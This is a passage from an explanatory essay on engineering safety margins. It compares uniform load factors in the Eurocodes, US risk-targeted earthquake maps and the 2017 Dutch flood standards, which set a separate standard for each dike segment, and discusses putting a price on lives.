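These probabilities are rounded, and the exact values differ by a factor of seven or eight from one class to the next. For the rod, a 10% change in strength is nearly enough to produce that difference. Under the load that varies by 30%, raising the rod's safety factor of 2.48 by 10% increases β from 3.8 to 4.26, and lowering it by 10% reduces β to 3.29. The effect is this large because, far out in the tail of a normal curve, a little extra strength removes most of the remaining probability of failure.

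The result depends on the shape of the curve and its spread. With lognormal curves and the same starting β of 3.8, an extra 10% cuts the probability of failure by a factor of 19 if the load varies by 10%, but by a factor of less than four if it varies by 30%. A single multiplier for a whole class therefore gives the least benefit where loads vary most.

Countries also attach the same multipliers to different targets. Danish Standards' *National Annex to Eurocode 0* (2021) uses 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 with minimum yearly β values of 3.8, 4.3 and 4.7, while the European draft lists yearly values of 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2. Part of the gap may come from different ways of calculating β, since the European yearly values assume that failures in different years are independent. Denmark also draws the classes differently, putting a block of flats in the highest class if its top floor is more than 12 metres above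 the ground. For that class, it also requires a check by someone who did not work on the design, to catch errors that the load multiplier is not meant to cover.

### Putting a price on lives

When a failure can kill people, the designer has to either include their deaths in *D* or deal with them separately. JCSS calls the optimal reliability controversial in such cases because calculating it leads to an "economic equivalent of human life".

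Van Dantzig looked for the value of a life in what the state already paid to prevent deaths, for example at railway crossings and in factories. The state spent very large sums on a few dangers that caught the public imagination, but refused small sums that would have saved many lives elsewhere. He then tried doubling the material damage to account for the deaths. He calculated that this implied a price of about 100,000 guilders per death, which he thought far too high for a general rule. In fact, dividing the 1.5 to 2 billion guilders of damage by 1,800 deaths gives about a million.

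The best dike height grows with the logarithm of the damage *D*, so this dispute affects it less than one might expect. Doubling *D* raises the best height by only about 23 cm at Hook of Holland, and any price van Dantzig considered acceptable would barely have raised it. He found that result unacceptable too, because adding a centimetre to a dike on behalf of human lives made no sense to him. He concluded that the responsible authorities should choose a multiplier for the damage, because there was no scientific way to determine one.

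Later engineers have tried to keep lives out of *D*. *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design* warns that JCSS's targets come from monetary optimisation and do not guarantee an acceptable level of life safety. The paper adds a separate minimum, based on the cost of saving one more life. As Köhler explains it, the owner must keep adding strength as long as doing so saves lives for less than society is willing to pay per life. In terms of the earlier formula, this is the cheapest margin when *D* is replaced by the expected number of deaths times the amount society will pay per life. The minimum only matters if that figure exceeds the total cost of failure. At $2.8 million per life, it would not affect a building whose collapse would cost $30 million and kill five people, but it would if the collapse killed twenty. *Reliability and risk acceptance criteria for civil engineering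 structures*, a review of such rules, likewise finds that economics mostly decides the best design and that human safety needs a separate check only in special cases.

Elsewhere, though, engineers again put a price on preventing a death, often deriving it from the life quality index. *Decision modeling and acceptance criteria* explains that this index combines national income per person, life expectancy and working time. The price is the cost that leaves the index unchanged. With a 3% interest rate, the figures Köhler reproduces are $3.5 million for Norway, $2.8 million for the United States and $48,000 for Mali. For buildings that put equal numbers of people at risk, the rule would allow a failure probability 59 times as high in Mali as in the United States if steel cost the same in both countries.

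Supporters have two replies. Köhler says that the figures describe what a society can afford to spend on small reductions in risk, and that a person's value cannot be expressed in money. Lentz (2007), in *Acceptability of Civil Engineering Decisions Involving Human Consequences*, notes that safer structures usually cost more and so reduce people's disposable income. A poor country that built to Norwegian standards would have less left for clinics and clean water, which might save more lives. This is a good reason not to copy Norway's minimum, but it leaves open who should bear the remaining risk, since the people under the roof may not be the ones who saved the money.

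Some countries limit the risk to each individual instead. In Vrouwenvelder's version, the yearly failure probability times the chance that a failure kills a given person must stay below some multiple of 1 in 100,000. This rule protects a lone night watchman as well as a crowd, and it doesn't require putting a price on a life. But the multiple can depend on the cost of safety and on how voluntary the risk is, so money can still affect the decision.

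### When the answer is not to build

The formula gives the cheapest margin for a structure once the decision to build it has been made. JCSS's table stops at a cost ratio of 10. Above that, if the damage is also large in absolute terms, JCSS regards the consequences as extreme and recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may show that the structure should not be built.

The tail also affects whether the platform is worth having. With an exponential tail, the cheapest margin and the remaining expected loss together cost *c*(*m* + *a*). For the rod, this is about $950 when the damage is $1 million and $1,180 when it is $10 million, so higher stakes alone will rarely make a useful platform not worth having. With the power law, the total rises from about $3,200 to $7,000 and keeps growing as a power of the stakes, so if the platform's benefit is fixed, the total will exceed it once the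 damage is large enough.

Expected loss may also be the wrong measure for a disaster that can happen only once. Van Dantzig doubted whether there were enough comparable risks for good and bad luck to average out. He also expected the damage to jump once a flood covered more land than the country had the resources to reclaim, and nobody could know in advance where that point was. The draft European code has a class for extreme consequences, above the one for grandstands, but no load multiplier for that class. According to the draft, such structures may need rules beyond those in the code.

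## What happens when every building gets the same margin?

The European code multiplies wind, snow and occupancy loads by the same partial factor, 1.50, and aims for a β of 3.8 over fifty years. But some loads and materials vary more than others. In *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023) calculated how far the resulting designs depart from the target reliability.

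### One factor for snow, wind and people

They defined 810 design situations. Each one combined a material and a way of failing, such as a steel beam in bending, with a permanent load and one variable load. The variable load made up between 10% and 80% of the total. They sized each part to just pass the code's check, then calculated its β. Common designs counted for more in the average, with a weight of 40% for concrete in bending and under 2% for aluminium.

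The average β was 3.74, close to the target, but individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. These values correspond to fifty-year failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 300,000, compared with a target of 1 in 14,000. The least reliable design was about 2,400 times as likely to fail as the most reliable, although both satisfied the same code.

One cause is that the factor of 1.50 multiplies characteristic values that already contain different amounts of margin. In the study's model, the characteristic snow load is about equal to the average of the greatest snow load in fifty years. The characteristic wind load is 12% above the corresponding average, and the characteristic occupancy load is 35% above it. Köhler and colleagues then searched for separate factors that would bring the 810 values of β as close as possible to 3.8. The table shows both sets of factors, and the total margin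 each one gives over the average greatest load:

| Load | Code's factor | Total margin | Calibrated factor | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1.50 | 1.52 | 2.35 | 2.38 |
| Wind | 1.50 | 1.68 | 1.94 | 2.17 |
| Occupancy | 1.50 | 2.03 | 1.60 | 2.16 |

Using the same safety factor for all three loads in the model gives them unequal margins. The unequal factors bring those margins close together, though snow still gets a slightly larger margin because it is the most variable load.

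The factor on permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19, and the standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24. A design whose β is 0.46 below the target has nearly six times the intended probability of failure, and one 0.24 below has about two and a half times. Most of the remaining scatter was between materials, whose own factors the study left unchanged.

Countries can also choose between three rules for combining loads. The figures above come from the simplest, which applies both load factors in full. The second reduces one of the loads in each check, and the third leaves the variable load out of one check. Both make reliability more consistent across buildings but lower on average. The standard deviation of β falls to 0.39 and 0.37 respectively, and its average falls to 3.51 and 3.48.

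National choices widen the range further. The European Commission's research centre, JRC, calculated β for parts designed with the values different countries had chosen. The results ran from 2.9 for a floor slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. JRC still judged reliability to be generally good, since a whole structure is normally more reliable than one of its parts.

### Margin hidden in the maps

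Köhler and colleagues caution against relying too much on the average, which depends on the probability curves they assumed. They consider the scatter a more robust result. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) also found large scatter. Average reliability generally exceeded the target, but a non-negligible share of designs fell short. The paper also found the code's separate target for a single year to be conservative.

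The averages may look too low because the models omit margin that the code contains elsewhere. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2023), in *Calibration of partial factors for actions in the Eurocodes*, compared the characteristic loads on Germany's official maps with values calculated from weather measurements. The calculated snow loads were on average 71% of the mapped values, and the calculated wind pressures were 83%. For a set of common designs, the average β was 3.82 when they ignored this difference and between 3.90 and 3.98 when they included it, depending on how they modelled it.

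Including the difference also lowered the calibrated factor for snow from 2.52 to between 1.80 and 1.96, and the factor for wind from 2.14 to between 1.76 and 2.00. With the permanent factor held at 1.35, the best single factor for all variable loads was between 1.47 and 1.52, almost exactly what the code already uses. In their 2025 article, Formichi and colleagues conclude that the code meets its target once one accounts for the maps, and that raising the factors would waste material.

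This is a good defence of the average margin but a weaker one of a uniform margin, because the hidden margin varies. On the curve that Formichi and colleagues assume for wind, the measured value would exceed the map's at about one place in five, so the hidden margin there would be negative. The calibrated factor for occupancy also stayed at 1.56, well below the factors for snow and wind.

Hidden margin can also disappear by accident. *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) argues that code-writers need to account for it explicitly when they replace a standard model with a more advanced one. If Germany redrew its snow map from the measurements and kept the factor of 1.50, design snow loads would fall by 29% on average. The better map would reduce uncertainty but also remove margin that nobody had recorded as part of the safety factor.

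The calibrated factors are not very precise. Formichi and colleagues found that many combinations of factors came almost equally close to the target, so small changes in the assumed curves could shift the best combination considerably. The best factor they calculated for permanent loads was also only 1.10, which they doubt designers would accept because it leaves very little margin if a floor turns out heavier than the drawings show.

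The second generation of the European code keeps the factors of 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.50 for variable loads, with a central target reliability index of 3.8. According to Formichi, the technical report behind it discussed separate factors almost identical to those of Köhler and colleagues, and a simpler pair, 1.20 for permanent loads and 1.75 for all variable loads. The report recommended against so large a change because of doubts about the theory, the good record of existing buildings and the possible economic consequences. The United Kingdom will withdraw the first generation in March 2028.

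Separate factors can work in a code, however. The *fib Model Code 2020*, an international model code for concrete structures, sets separate factors for different types of load. *Investigating calibration potential of load partial factors in fib Model Code 2020* (2025) found that these made reliability more even, though the factors for permanent loads could still be improved.

### The same shaking across the United States

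American earthquake engineers tried to equalise the hazard instead of the safety factor. Their maps show how strongly the ground is expected to shake a building at each site. Before 1997, the maps were loosely based on shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, which happens about once in 475 years. In California, where strong earthquakes are frequent, such shaking is already unusually violent, but in the centre and east of the country this standard could miss the main danger. Scientists then believed they had to consider periods of more than 2,000 years to capture a repeat of the great earthquakes of 1811–12 near New Madrid, Missouri.

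According to BSSC (2019), the council that drafts the rules for the maps, the engineers wanted a single return period for the whole country because it would be fair and easy to use. From 1997, except near major active faults, the maps showed the level of shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, which is a return period of about 2,475 years. Designers used two-thirds of the mapped value because engineers judged that ordinary buildings could withstand about 1.5 times their design shaking without collapsing.

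Equal hazard doesn't guarantee equal collapse risk, because buildings don't all collapse at exactly the mapped shaking. They differ in construction and materials, and two earthquakes of the same strength can shake a building in different patterns. Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007), in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*, described this uncertainty with a *fragility curve*, which gives the probability of collapse at each level of shaking. They assumed a lognormal curve with a 10% chance of collapse at the mapped level and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the logarithm of a building's strength, so a typical building could withstand about 2.8 times the mapped shaking.

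To get the risk of collapse, they combined this curve with the site's *hazard curve*, which gives the yearly probability *H*(*c*) that shaking exceeds a level *c*. If *f*(*c*) is the probability density of the building's strength, the yearly collapse probability is

$$P = \int_0^\infty H(c)\,f(c)\,dc$$

For each strength the building might have, the integral multiplies the probability that shaking exceeds that strength by how likely the building is to have it, then adds the results. If the years are independent, the probability of collapse within 50 years is then 1 − (1 − *P*)⁵⁰.

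A simplified example shows why the shape of the hazard curve matters. Suppose two towns have the same mapped shaking, with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. In both, one building in ten can withstand only half that level and the other nine can withstand twice that level. The first town has frequent moderate earthquakes, so the chance of exceeding half the mapped level in 50 years is 10%, and the chance of exceeding twice the level is 0.2%. The average collapse risk is

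$$0.1 \times 10\% + 0.9 \times 0.2\% = 1.18\%$$

In the second town, earthquakes are rare but can be very strong. The chances are 4% for weak buildings and 0.4% for the others, so the average risk is 0.76%. Weak buildings account for most of the difference between the towns, because moderate shaking that would destroy them is much more common in the first town.

Luco and colleagues found a similar difference between two real sites. The mapped shaking for a low building was 1.38g at a site near San Francisco and 1.29g at one near Memphis, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The computed risk of collapse in 50 years was 1.1% near San Francisco and 0.7% near Memphis. The risk differed by almost a factor of four between some other places in the country.

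They then worked backwards, adjusting the mapped value until the collapse risk was 1%, roughly the existing average in the western states. A higher mapped value means a stronger building, which moves the fragility curve towards stronger shaking. The San Francisco value rose by 4%, to 1.44g. The Memphis value fell by 19%, to 1.04g, which raised the computed risk there by only 0.3 percentage points.

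This reform also settled a political dispute. Some cities in the south-east had refused to adopt the 2% maps, which showed shaking comparable to California's, objecting that they would have to build for a lower risk than California did. According to *New "Risk-Targeted" Seismic Maps Introduced into Building Codes* (2012), a bulletin from the federal earthquake programme NEHRP, the American load standard ASCE 7 adopted the new maps in its 2010 edition, and the model building code followed in 2012. Design forces fell by up to 30% around New Madrid and along the coasts of South Carolina and Oregon, and rose by about 20% around Sacramento.

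### Where the risk is still uneven

The 1% depends on the assumed fragility curve. Luco and colleagues found that changing the curve's spread from 0.8 to 0.6 or 1.0 made little difference to the maps overall, but the maps were more sensitive to the assumed 10% chance of collapse at the mapped level. They used the same 10% for all buildings, but acknowledged that it could differ between structural systems. *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (Liel, Luco and colleagues, 2015) warns that the generic curve may also make designs too weak where one tectonic plate slides beneath another, or close to a fault, where shaking can arrive as a strong pulse.

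A bigger exception applies near active faults, where the code caps the design shaking. If a fault produces a large earthquake every 250 years, only one in ten of those earthquakes exceeds the shaking that a nearby site experiences once in 2,500 years. The engineers who drew up the 1997 maps thought it unreasonable to design for such extreme values, and suspected that the values partly reflected crude prediction formulas. They capped the mapped value at the level that a large earthquake on the fault has a 16% chance of exceeding.

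The cap increases the risk of collapse because these faults often produce large earthquakes. On the 2014 maps, the computed risk near Californian faults reached 9.45% in 50 years, more than nine times the target. According to BSSC, the mapped shaking had a return period of only a few hundred years in parts of California, but over 3,000 years in parts of the central states.

The capped sites are better protected than most by another measure, the chance that the large earthquake, if it occurs, will exceed the mapped shaking. That chance is 16% at the capped sites and usually higher elsewhere. For a low building in Memphis, a repeat of the New Madrid earthquakes had about a 30% chance of exceeding even the shaking with a return period of 2,475 years. A building near a fault in California therefore has a greater risk of collapse over 50 years, but any one large earthquake is less likely to exceed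 its mapped shaking.

BSSC considered removing the caps. With a return period of about 1,250 years, the whole country could have had a roughly uniform collapse risk of 1.5%. But a major earthquake near Charleston or New York would then have had about a 50% chance of exceeding the mapped shaking for low buildings, which the committee found unacceptable. Some members proposed keeping the 1% target for most sites and letting it rise gradually towards the faults. The committee rejected this too, because it was unwilling to specify a higher risk for anyone. It preferred to leave the risk near faults as "an essentially uncontrolled outcome of a magnitude selection process". This keeps an awkward number out of the code, but people near the faults bear the extra risk either way. With a stated target, they could at least have seen how large that risk was meant to be.

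The current edition, ASCE 7-22, keeps both the 1% target and the cap. The formula appears in USGS's *Gridded risk-targeted spectral response acceleration data and 84th-percentile spectral acceleration data*, published by the US Geological Survey:

$$\text{mapped value} = \min[\text{risk-targeted value},\ \max(\text{84th percentile},\ \text{lower limit})]$$

The 84th percentile is the level with a 16% chance of being exceeded in the chosen earthquake. The lower limit stops the cap from applying where the shaking is only moderate. Under the new edition, engineers now choose the earthquake from the scenarios that contribute to the hazard at the site, because the latest model of California's faults no longer assigns each fault a single typical magnitude. FEMA (2024), the federal emergency agency, bases the seismic maps for the 2024 building codes on this edition.

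Cook, Liel and colleagues (2019), in *Implications of seismic design values for economic losses*, simulated earthquake damage to modern concrete, steel and wood buildings. Expected financial losses varied with building type and site, even under maps designed for equal collapse risk. One reason is that a building can need expensive repairs without coming close to collapse. At sites in the study where design values were capped, those values were up to 30% lower than the uncapped maps would have required, and expected losses were up to 40% higher.

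### What should be equal?

A rule can keep the safety factor, the hazard, the failure probability or the expected loss equal across structures, but keeping one of them equal generally lets the others vary. Suppose an owner needs two platforms, each hanging from one rod. Both loads average 10 kN, and the strength of both rods varies by 10%. The load on the first platform varies by 10%, and its collapse would cost $1 million. The load on the second varies by 30%, and its collapse would cost $10 million. With normal curves, four possible rules give these results for the first and second platforms:

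| Kept equal | Mean strength | Failure probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety factor of 2 | 20 and 20 kN | 4 in a million and 3 in 1,000 | $4 and $28,000 |
| Hazard | 18.1 and 24.2 kN | 5 and 11 in 100,000 | $46 and $1,100 |
| Failure probability | 17.7 and 24.8 kN | 7 and 7 in 100,000 | $72 and $720 |
| Expected loss | 17.7 and 27.7 kN | 7 in 100,000 and 7 in a million | $72 and $72 |

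Under the hazard rule, each rod's mean strength is 1.5 times the load that has a 2% chance of being exceeded. This removes most, but not all, of the difference in failure probability, much as the 1997 earthquake maps did.

The rules further down the table require more information. The owner needs to know only the average load to apply the same safety factor. Equal hazard also requires the probability curve of the load, equal failure probability adds the curve of the rod's strength, and equal expected loss adds an estimate of the damage. Each additional estimate can be wrong, so a rule meant to equalize something more meaningful may fail to do so.

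The choice also depends on whom the margin is meant to protect. Requiring equal failure probability protects people under either platform equally from collapse, whatever the platforms are worth, while requiring equal expected loss gives more protection to whatever would be most expensive to lose. Van Dantzig's method minimises total cost instead, so both the failure probability and the remaining expected loss can differ between structures.

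## What changed when the Netherlands set flood standards dike by dike?

Dutch law used to set one flood standard for everything inside a ring of dikes. Since 2017, it has set a standard for each stretch of dike. Before the change, the government considered multiplying every existing standard by the same factor, and economists calculated what that would have cost.

### One calculation for a whole country

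After the flood of 1953, the government's Delta Committee applied van Dantzig's cost-benefit method only to Central Holland, which had the most people and property to lose. Its dikes had to withstand a sea level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year. Kind (2014), in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, reports that the committee set standards for the rest of the coast by comparing each area's potential damage with Central Holland's, ignoring what it would cost to protect each area. Kind also reports that in 1993 another committee considered only standards of 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250 per year for the big rivers, because dike works had already done so much harm to the landscape.

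Parliament wrote these standards into law in 1996. Each applied to a whole *dike ring*, an area enclosed by dikes, dunes or high ground. According to *Dutch flood protection policy and measures based on risk assessment* (Jorissen, Kraaij and Tromp, 2016), the standards already varied by place, from 1 in 250 a year on the upper Meuse to 1 in 10,000 a year in Central Holland. Only one of them came from weighing costs against benefits.

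In the half-century after the 1953 flood, the Dutch population almost doubled and the economy grew fivefold. In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making every standard at least ten times stricter, at an estimated cost of 11.5 billion euros. Van Dantzig's method partly supports this, because it implies that a country with five times as much to lose should want dikes about five times less likely to fail, if nothing else has changed. But applying one multiplier everywhere only makes sense if the old standards were in the right proportion to each other.

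### Working out a standard for each area

The government had also asked for a cost-benefit analysis of all 53 large dike rings. Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues (2014), in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, describe how they did it. Van Dantzig had looked for a single best height. They also had to decide when to raise each dike, because the water rises, the land sinks and the economy grows. In their model the yearly flood probability is

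$$P(t) = P_0\,e^{-\alpha(h - \eta t)}$$

where *h* is the height added so far, η is the yearly rise of the water relative to the dike, and α describes how quickly extra height makes a flood less likely. A computer then searched for the heights and dates that minimised the cost of dike works plus expected flood damage over 300 years, with later costs discounted at 5.5% a year.

Part of the cost of raising a dike is fixed, so it is cheaper to add a lot of height at long intervals. The flood probability therefore drops sharply after each project and rises slowly until the next. For most dikes, the cheapest step made a flood about ten times less likely. The economists proposed a flood probability midway through this cycle as the legal standard. A dike reaches that probability roughly twenty years before the next reinforcement has to be finished, which is about how long a large Dutch dike project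 takes.

A much shorter formula gives nearly the same answers. Let *D* be the damage from a flood, *K* the cost of making a flood ten times less likely, and *r* the interest rate. For floods that can happen every year, van Dantzig's optimum is

$$P = \frac{rK}{D \ln 10}$$

At 5.5% interest, one over *P* comes to about 42 times *D*/*K*. When Kind fitted a line to the computer's results for 73 dike stretches, the multiplier was 38. Some of those results, with the standards as yearly flood probabilities, were:

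| Area | Damage in 2050 | Cost of a tenfold reduction | Old standard | Ten times stricter | Computed optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Rotterdam | €75 billion | €348 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 13,700 |
| Betuwe, between the rivers | €71 billion | €850 million | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Zutphen, on the IJssel | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 8,700 |
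| Gelderse Vallei, Rhine side | €58 billion | €14 million | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 159,600 |
| Western Zeeuws-Vlaanderen, on the coast | €1.9 billion | €280 million | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 200 |

Zutphen has less than a tenth as much to lose as the area near Rotterdam, but its dikes cost about a tenth as much to improve, so their optimal flood standards are fairly close. The Betuwe has almost as much to lose as the Rotterdam area, but its long dikes are expensive to raise. The first Delta Committee's comparison of damages would not have accounted for these differences in cost.

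The tenfold rule would have made western Zeeuws-Vlaanderen 200 times safer than the optimum and left the Gelderse Vallei with a flood probability about 13 times too high.

The economists found too little protection in three regions: parts of the Rhine and Meuse, southern Flevoland with the fast-growing city of Almere, and some areas near Rotterdam. Standards in the north and south-west looked stricter than necessary. This was roughly the reverse of the existing pattern, in which standards followed the height of the land relative to the sea. More than 600 simulated floods showed that water depth matters more. Floodwater would reach four or five metres along the big rivers and much less on most of the coast.

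### How much to trust the results

To test the results, the economists varied the costs and damages at random, drawing 10,000 sets of values from 13 probability distributions. The optimum for a typical area was quite uncertain. For a best estimate of 1 in 2,000, the 80% interval ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. By van Dantzig's figure for Hook of Holland, 75 cm of dike height per factor of ten, that range corresponds to about half a metre. Most of the uncertainty came from the damage a flood would do in 2050.

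The ranking of the areas was much more robust, as one would expect if many of the errors are shared across areas. For example, if the economy grows faster than forecast, the optimum becomes stricter nearly everywhere. So the analysis is good evidence that the Gelderse Vallei needed more protection than Zeeuws-Vlaanderen, but weaker evidence for any particular number.

The random draws tested the inputs but not the model itself. They used a short formula instead of the full optimisation and did not vary the interest rate, which government rules had fixed. In the formula above, lowering the interest rate from 5.5% to 3% cuts the optimal flood probability by 45% everywhere.

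The model also assumed that dikes fail when water comes over the top. Kind reports that real flood probabilities were on average two to five times higher than the legal standards implied, partly because engineers had underestimated *piping*, in which water seeps under a dike and washes out the sand beneath it. The old standards referred to water levels, so comparing them with optimal flood probabilities makes the existing dikes look safer than they were. This weakens the finding of over-protection but doesn't overturn it in the clearest cases. If the real flood probability in western Zeeuws-Vlaanderen was five times the nominal 1 in 4,000, it was 1 in 800, still well below the optimum of 1 in 200.

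*Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* (den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok, 2025) extended van Dantzig's formula to include economic growth, rising water and waves that spill over the dike. For the same 73 stretches, its optimal return periods differed from Kind's by only about 5% on average, and by about 10% at an interest rate of 3%. Kind's figures are the computed optima that fed into the 2017 law, not the legal standards themselves, which also depend on other criteria. The close match supports Kind's arithmetic and shows that a fairly simple formula can replace a large computer model. It can't confirm that the inputs were right, because the recalculation used Kind's data on costs and damages and again left out piping.

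Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017), the official guide to the new law, says that measurements of the load on flood defences cover perhaps a hundred years. That is a long record by most standards, but engineers still have to extrapolate far beyond it to estimate the sea level expected once in 10,000 years. After very high water on the Rhine and Meuse in 1993 and 1995, they concluded that extreme river flows were more frequent than they had believed.

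### The saving of 7.8 billion euros

Eijgenraam and colleagues estimated that raising standards in the three regions would cost 3.7 billion euros, 7.8 billion less than raising them tenfold everywhere. It would cut expected flood damage in 2017 from about 300 million euros a year to 100 million. Even if spending the other 7.8 billion had prevented all the remaining damage, it would have saved 100 million a year, a return of about 1.3%. The economists put the first-year return on those extra investments at 1%, compared with at least 5.5% for the investments they recommended.

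This is a strong argument for spending the first few billion in the three regions. But the 7.8 billion is the difference between two estimates, and nobody built the more expensive version. The tenfold increase would also have made the dikes somewhat safer, so the two plans differ in more than price. The damage figures assume that the dikes only just met their old standards, but an inspection round completed in 2013 found 748 km that did not.

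The government accepted the analysis in 2012, and later that year the chairman of the second Delta Committee agreed that raising flood standards tenfold everywhere was unnecessary.

### The law since 2017

The new law divided the main flood defences into 234 segments, averaging 15 km in length. The threat and the consequences of a breach are roughly constant along each segment. Each segment has its own maximum flood probability, ranging from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million per year on the Expertise Network's map.

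The law starts from a rule that is the same for everyone. Nobody living behind these defences should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood:

$$\text{flood probability} \times \text{mortality} \times (1 - \text{share evacuated}) \le \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

A uniform limit on the risk to people leads to a different limit on how often each dike may fail. A dike's limit depends partly on mortality, the chance that a flood kills someone who is still in the area. In a large, deep polder, mortality is about 1%, so without evacuation the dike may fail at most once in 1,000 years. A small, deep polder fills quickly, so mortality can reach 10%, and the dike may then fail at most once in 10,000 years. If 90% of people can get out in time, both dikes may fail ten times as often.

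Where the economic optimum is stricter than this basic level of protection, the optimum applies. The calculation of the optimum counted each death as a loss of 6.7 million euros, based on surveys of what people would pay to reduce the risk of floods. The basic level determines the standard for about a third of the segments. For six segments in the south-west, lawmakers also considered that a single flood could kill a great many people. A segment can get a stricter standard for other reasons too, such as a nuclear power station behind the dike.

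The law sets a maximum flood probability for each dike segment and a lower *alert value*. When a segment's flood probability passes the alert value, the dike's manager must inform the minister and can begin preparing a reinforcement. This leaves time to do the work before the segment reaches the maximum.

The limits depend partly on where the segments begin and end. A long dike has more places where it can fail, so it has to be stronger than a short one to meet the same standard. If a long dike with a limit of 1 in 1,000 is split into three, each part needs a limit of about 1 in 3,000 for the whole dike to stay at 1 in 1,000. This makes the old and new standards hard to compare. In Central Holland, the limit went from 1 in 10,000 for the water level to between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 30,000 for a flood. The Expertise Network thinks the new law is stricter in practice for almost all segments in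 the country, mainly because it takes length into account, although some of the new limits look looser.

### What local standards cost

The studies cost little compared with the dikes. The ministry's contracts came to about 4 million euros, and Eijgenraam and colleagues estimate that other organisations spent several million more. For the studies, engineers divided the dikes into 652 sections and priced 20 possible height increases for each, checking every metre for houses, roads and other obstacles.

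The new standards take more work to apply. Managers have to assess each dike's strength as well as its height, using soil measurements that can be hundreds of metres apart. The law allows twelve years for each round of assessments, up from six. The new standards also changed which projects were most urgent, but some projects had already begun. Jorissen and colleagues explain that the programme let these continue because stopping them would have wasted money. It also added 13 projects that looked urgent under the new standards, before anyone had formally assessed the dikes.

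Reinforcement is still expensive. In a letter to parliament, *Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2025), the infrastructure minister estimated that meeting the standards by 2050 would cost another 14 to 23 billion euros, with about 12 billion available. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the economists' 3.7 billion, which covered only the move to stricter standards in three regions, but the shortfall shows that the modelled saving did not make the programme affordable. By January 2026 the authorities had finished 230 km of the 1,400 km that need strengthening. The government's Deltaprogramma for 2026 reports that 80% of people had the basic level of protection in 2020 and projects 83% by 2030.

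Local standards also have to be revised as knowledge of local conditions changes. The law requires a review every twelve years. The first review found no reason to change most of the standards, but the minister reported in Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma* (2026) that a change was worth considering for 36 segments. On the Wadden islands in the north, the 2017 calculations had been too pessimistic about evacuation. The minister now plans to relax one standard on Terschelling from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100, and those on Schiermonnikoog from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which removes most of the need for a planned reinforcement there. On Ameland and Vlieland, dikes had just been strengthened, so the revision came too late to save money on that work, but those dikes should now last longer before they need more.

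Regional politicians asked for a separate standard for the islands. The minister refused, arguing that the same method should set the standard for every dike and that an unnecessarily strict standard in one place takes money from dikes that need it elsewhere. The regional water authorities accepted the method but worried about how to explain it to residents.

Writing a local standard as a failure probability has another drawback. Den Heijer and colleagues compared designs for a dike at Grebbe, on the Rhine. A breach would do an estimated 25 billion euros of damage if the dike had a sand core, but only 8 billion if it had a clay core and steel sheet piles, because less water would get through. The legal standard is the same for both designs, so a manager who only has to meet it at the lowest construction cost has no reason to pay for the one that would limit the damage.

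## Why do engineers still keep simple, uniform factors?

The second generation of the European code keeps its uniform load factors, even though one acceptable design under them can be about 2,400 times as likely to fail as another. One reason is cost. The Dutch government could pay for studies of 652 dike sections because a single flood might do billions of euros of damage, but few owners would pay for a similar study before building a garage. Simple factors also have advantages unrelated to cost.

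### Rules that other people can check

A second engineer can check that the rod under the platform has a safety factor of 2 by dividing its strength by the expected load. If she is checking a β of 3.8, she also has to judge the probability curves, their spreads and whether load and strength are independent, and competent people can disagree about these.

A shared factor also lets organisations use each other's work. NASA's centres once had widely varying requirements, so engineers on joint projects had to verify identical hardware against different criteria. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* (Zipay, Modlin and Larsen) reports that complaints about this led to a common standard in 1996. The current version, NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022), still relies on fixed factors, and engineers need case-by-case approval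 to use probabilistic criteria.

A fixed factor is also harder to argue down. Raju and colleagues wrote their white paper after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, when investigators had asked NASA to restore a factor of 1.4 for the rings that attached the booster rockets to the fuel tank. They audited several projects and found that the fuel tank had no current waivers for its flight structure. But its own requirements already allowed some parts to have less than 1.4. If at least 75% of the load on a part was highly predictable, as weight and steady thrust are, the requirement was

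$$\text{factor} = 1.25\,q + 1.4\,(1 - q)$$

where *q* is the predictable share of the load. Below 75%, the factor was 1.4.

This is a sensible local margin, because it is smaller where engineers know the load better. But it also leaves room for argument, since reclassifying 1% of the load as predictable could cut the required factor from 1.40 to 1.29. The tank's specification even misstated the formula. Raju and colleagues recommended recording any reduction below the standard factor as a waiver instead of relaxing the requirement, and not treating any waiver as a precedent. Such exceptions are easier to spot when everyone knows that the standard factor is 1.4.

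### Casino odds and unknown dangers

Hansson has a more fundamental objection to replacing safety factors with probabilities. A gambler at a roulette table knows every possible outcome and its probability, but someone entering an unknown jungle may not even know what the dangers are. Hansson thinks most real decisions resemble the jungle, and he calls treating them like casino bets the "tuxedo fallacy." In his view, safety factors and multiple safety barriers avoid this fallacy because engineers can use them without knowing every danger and its probability.

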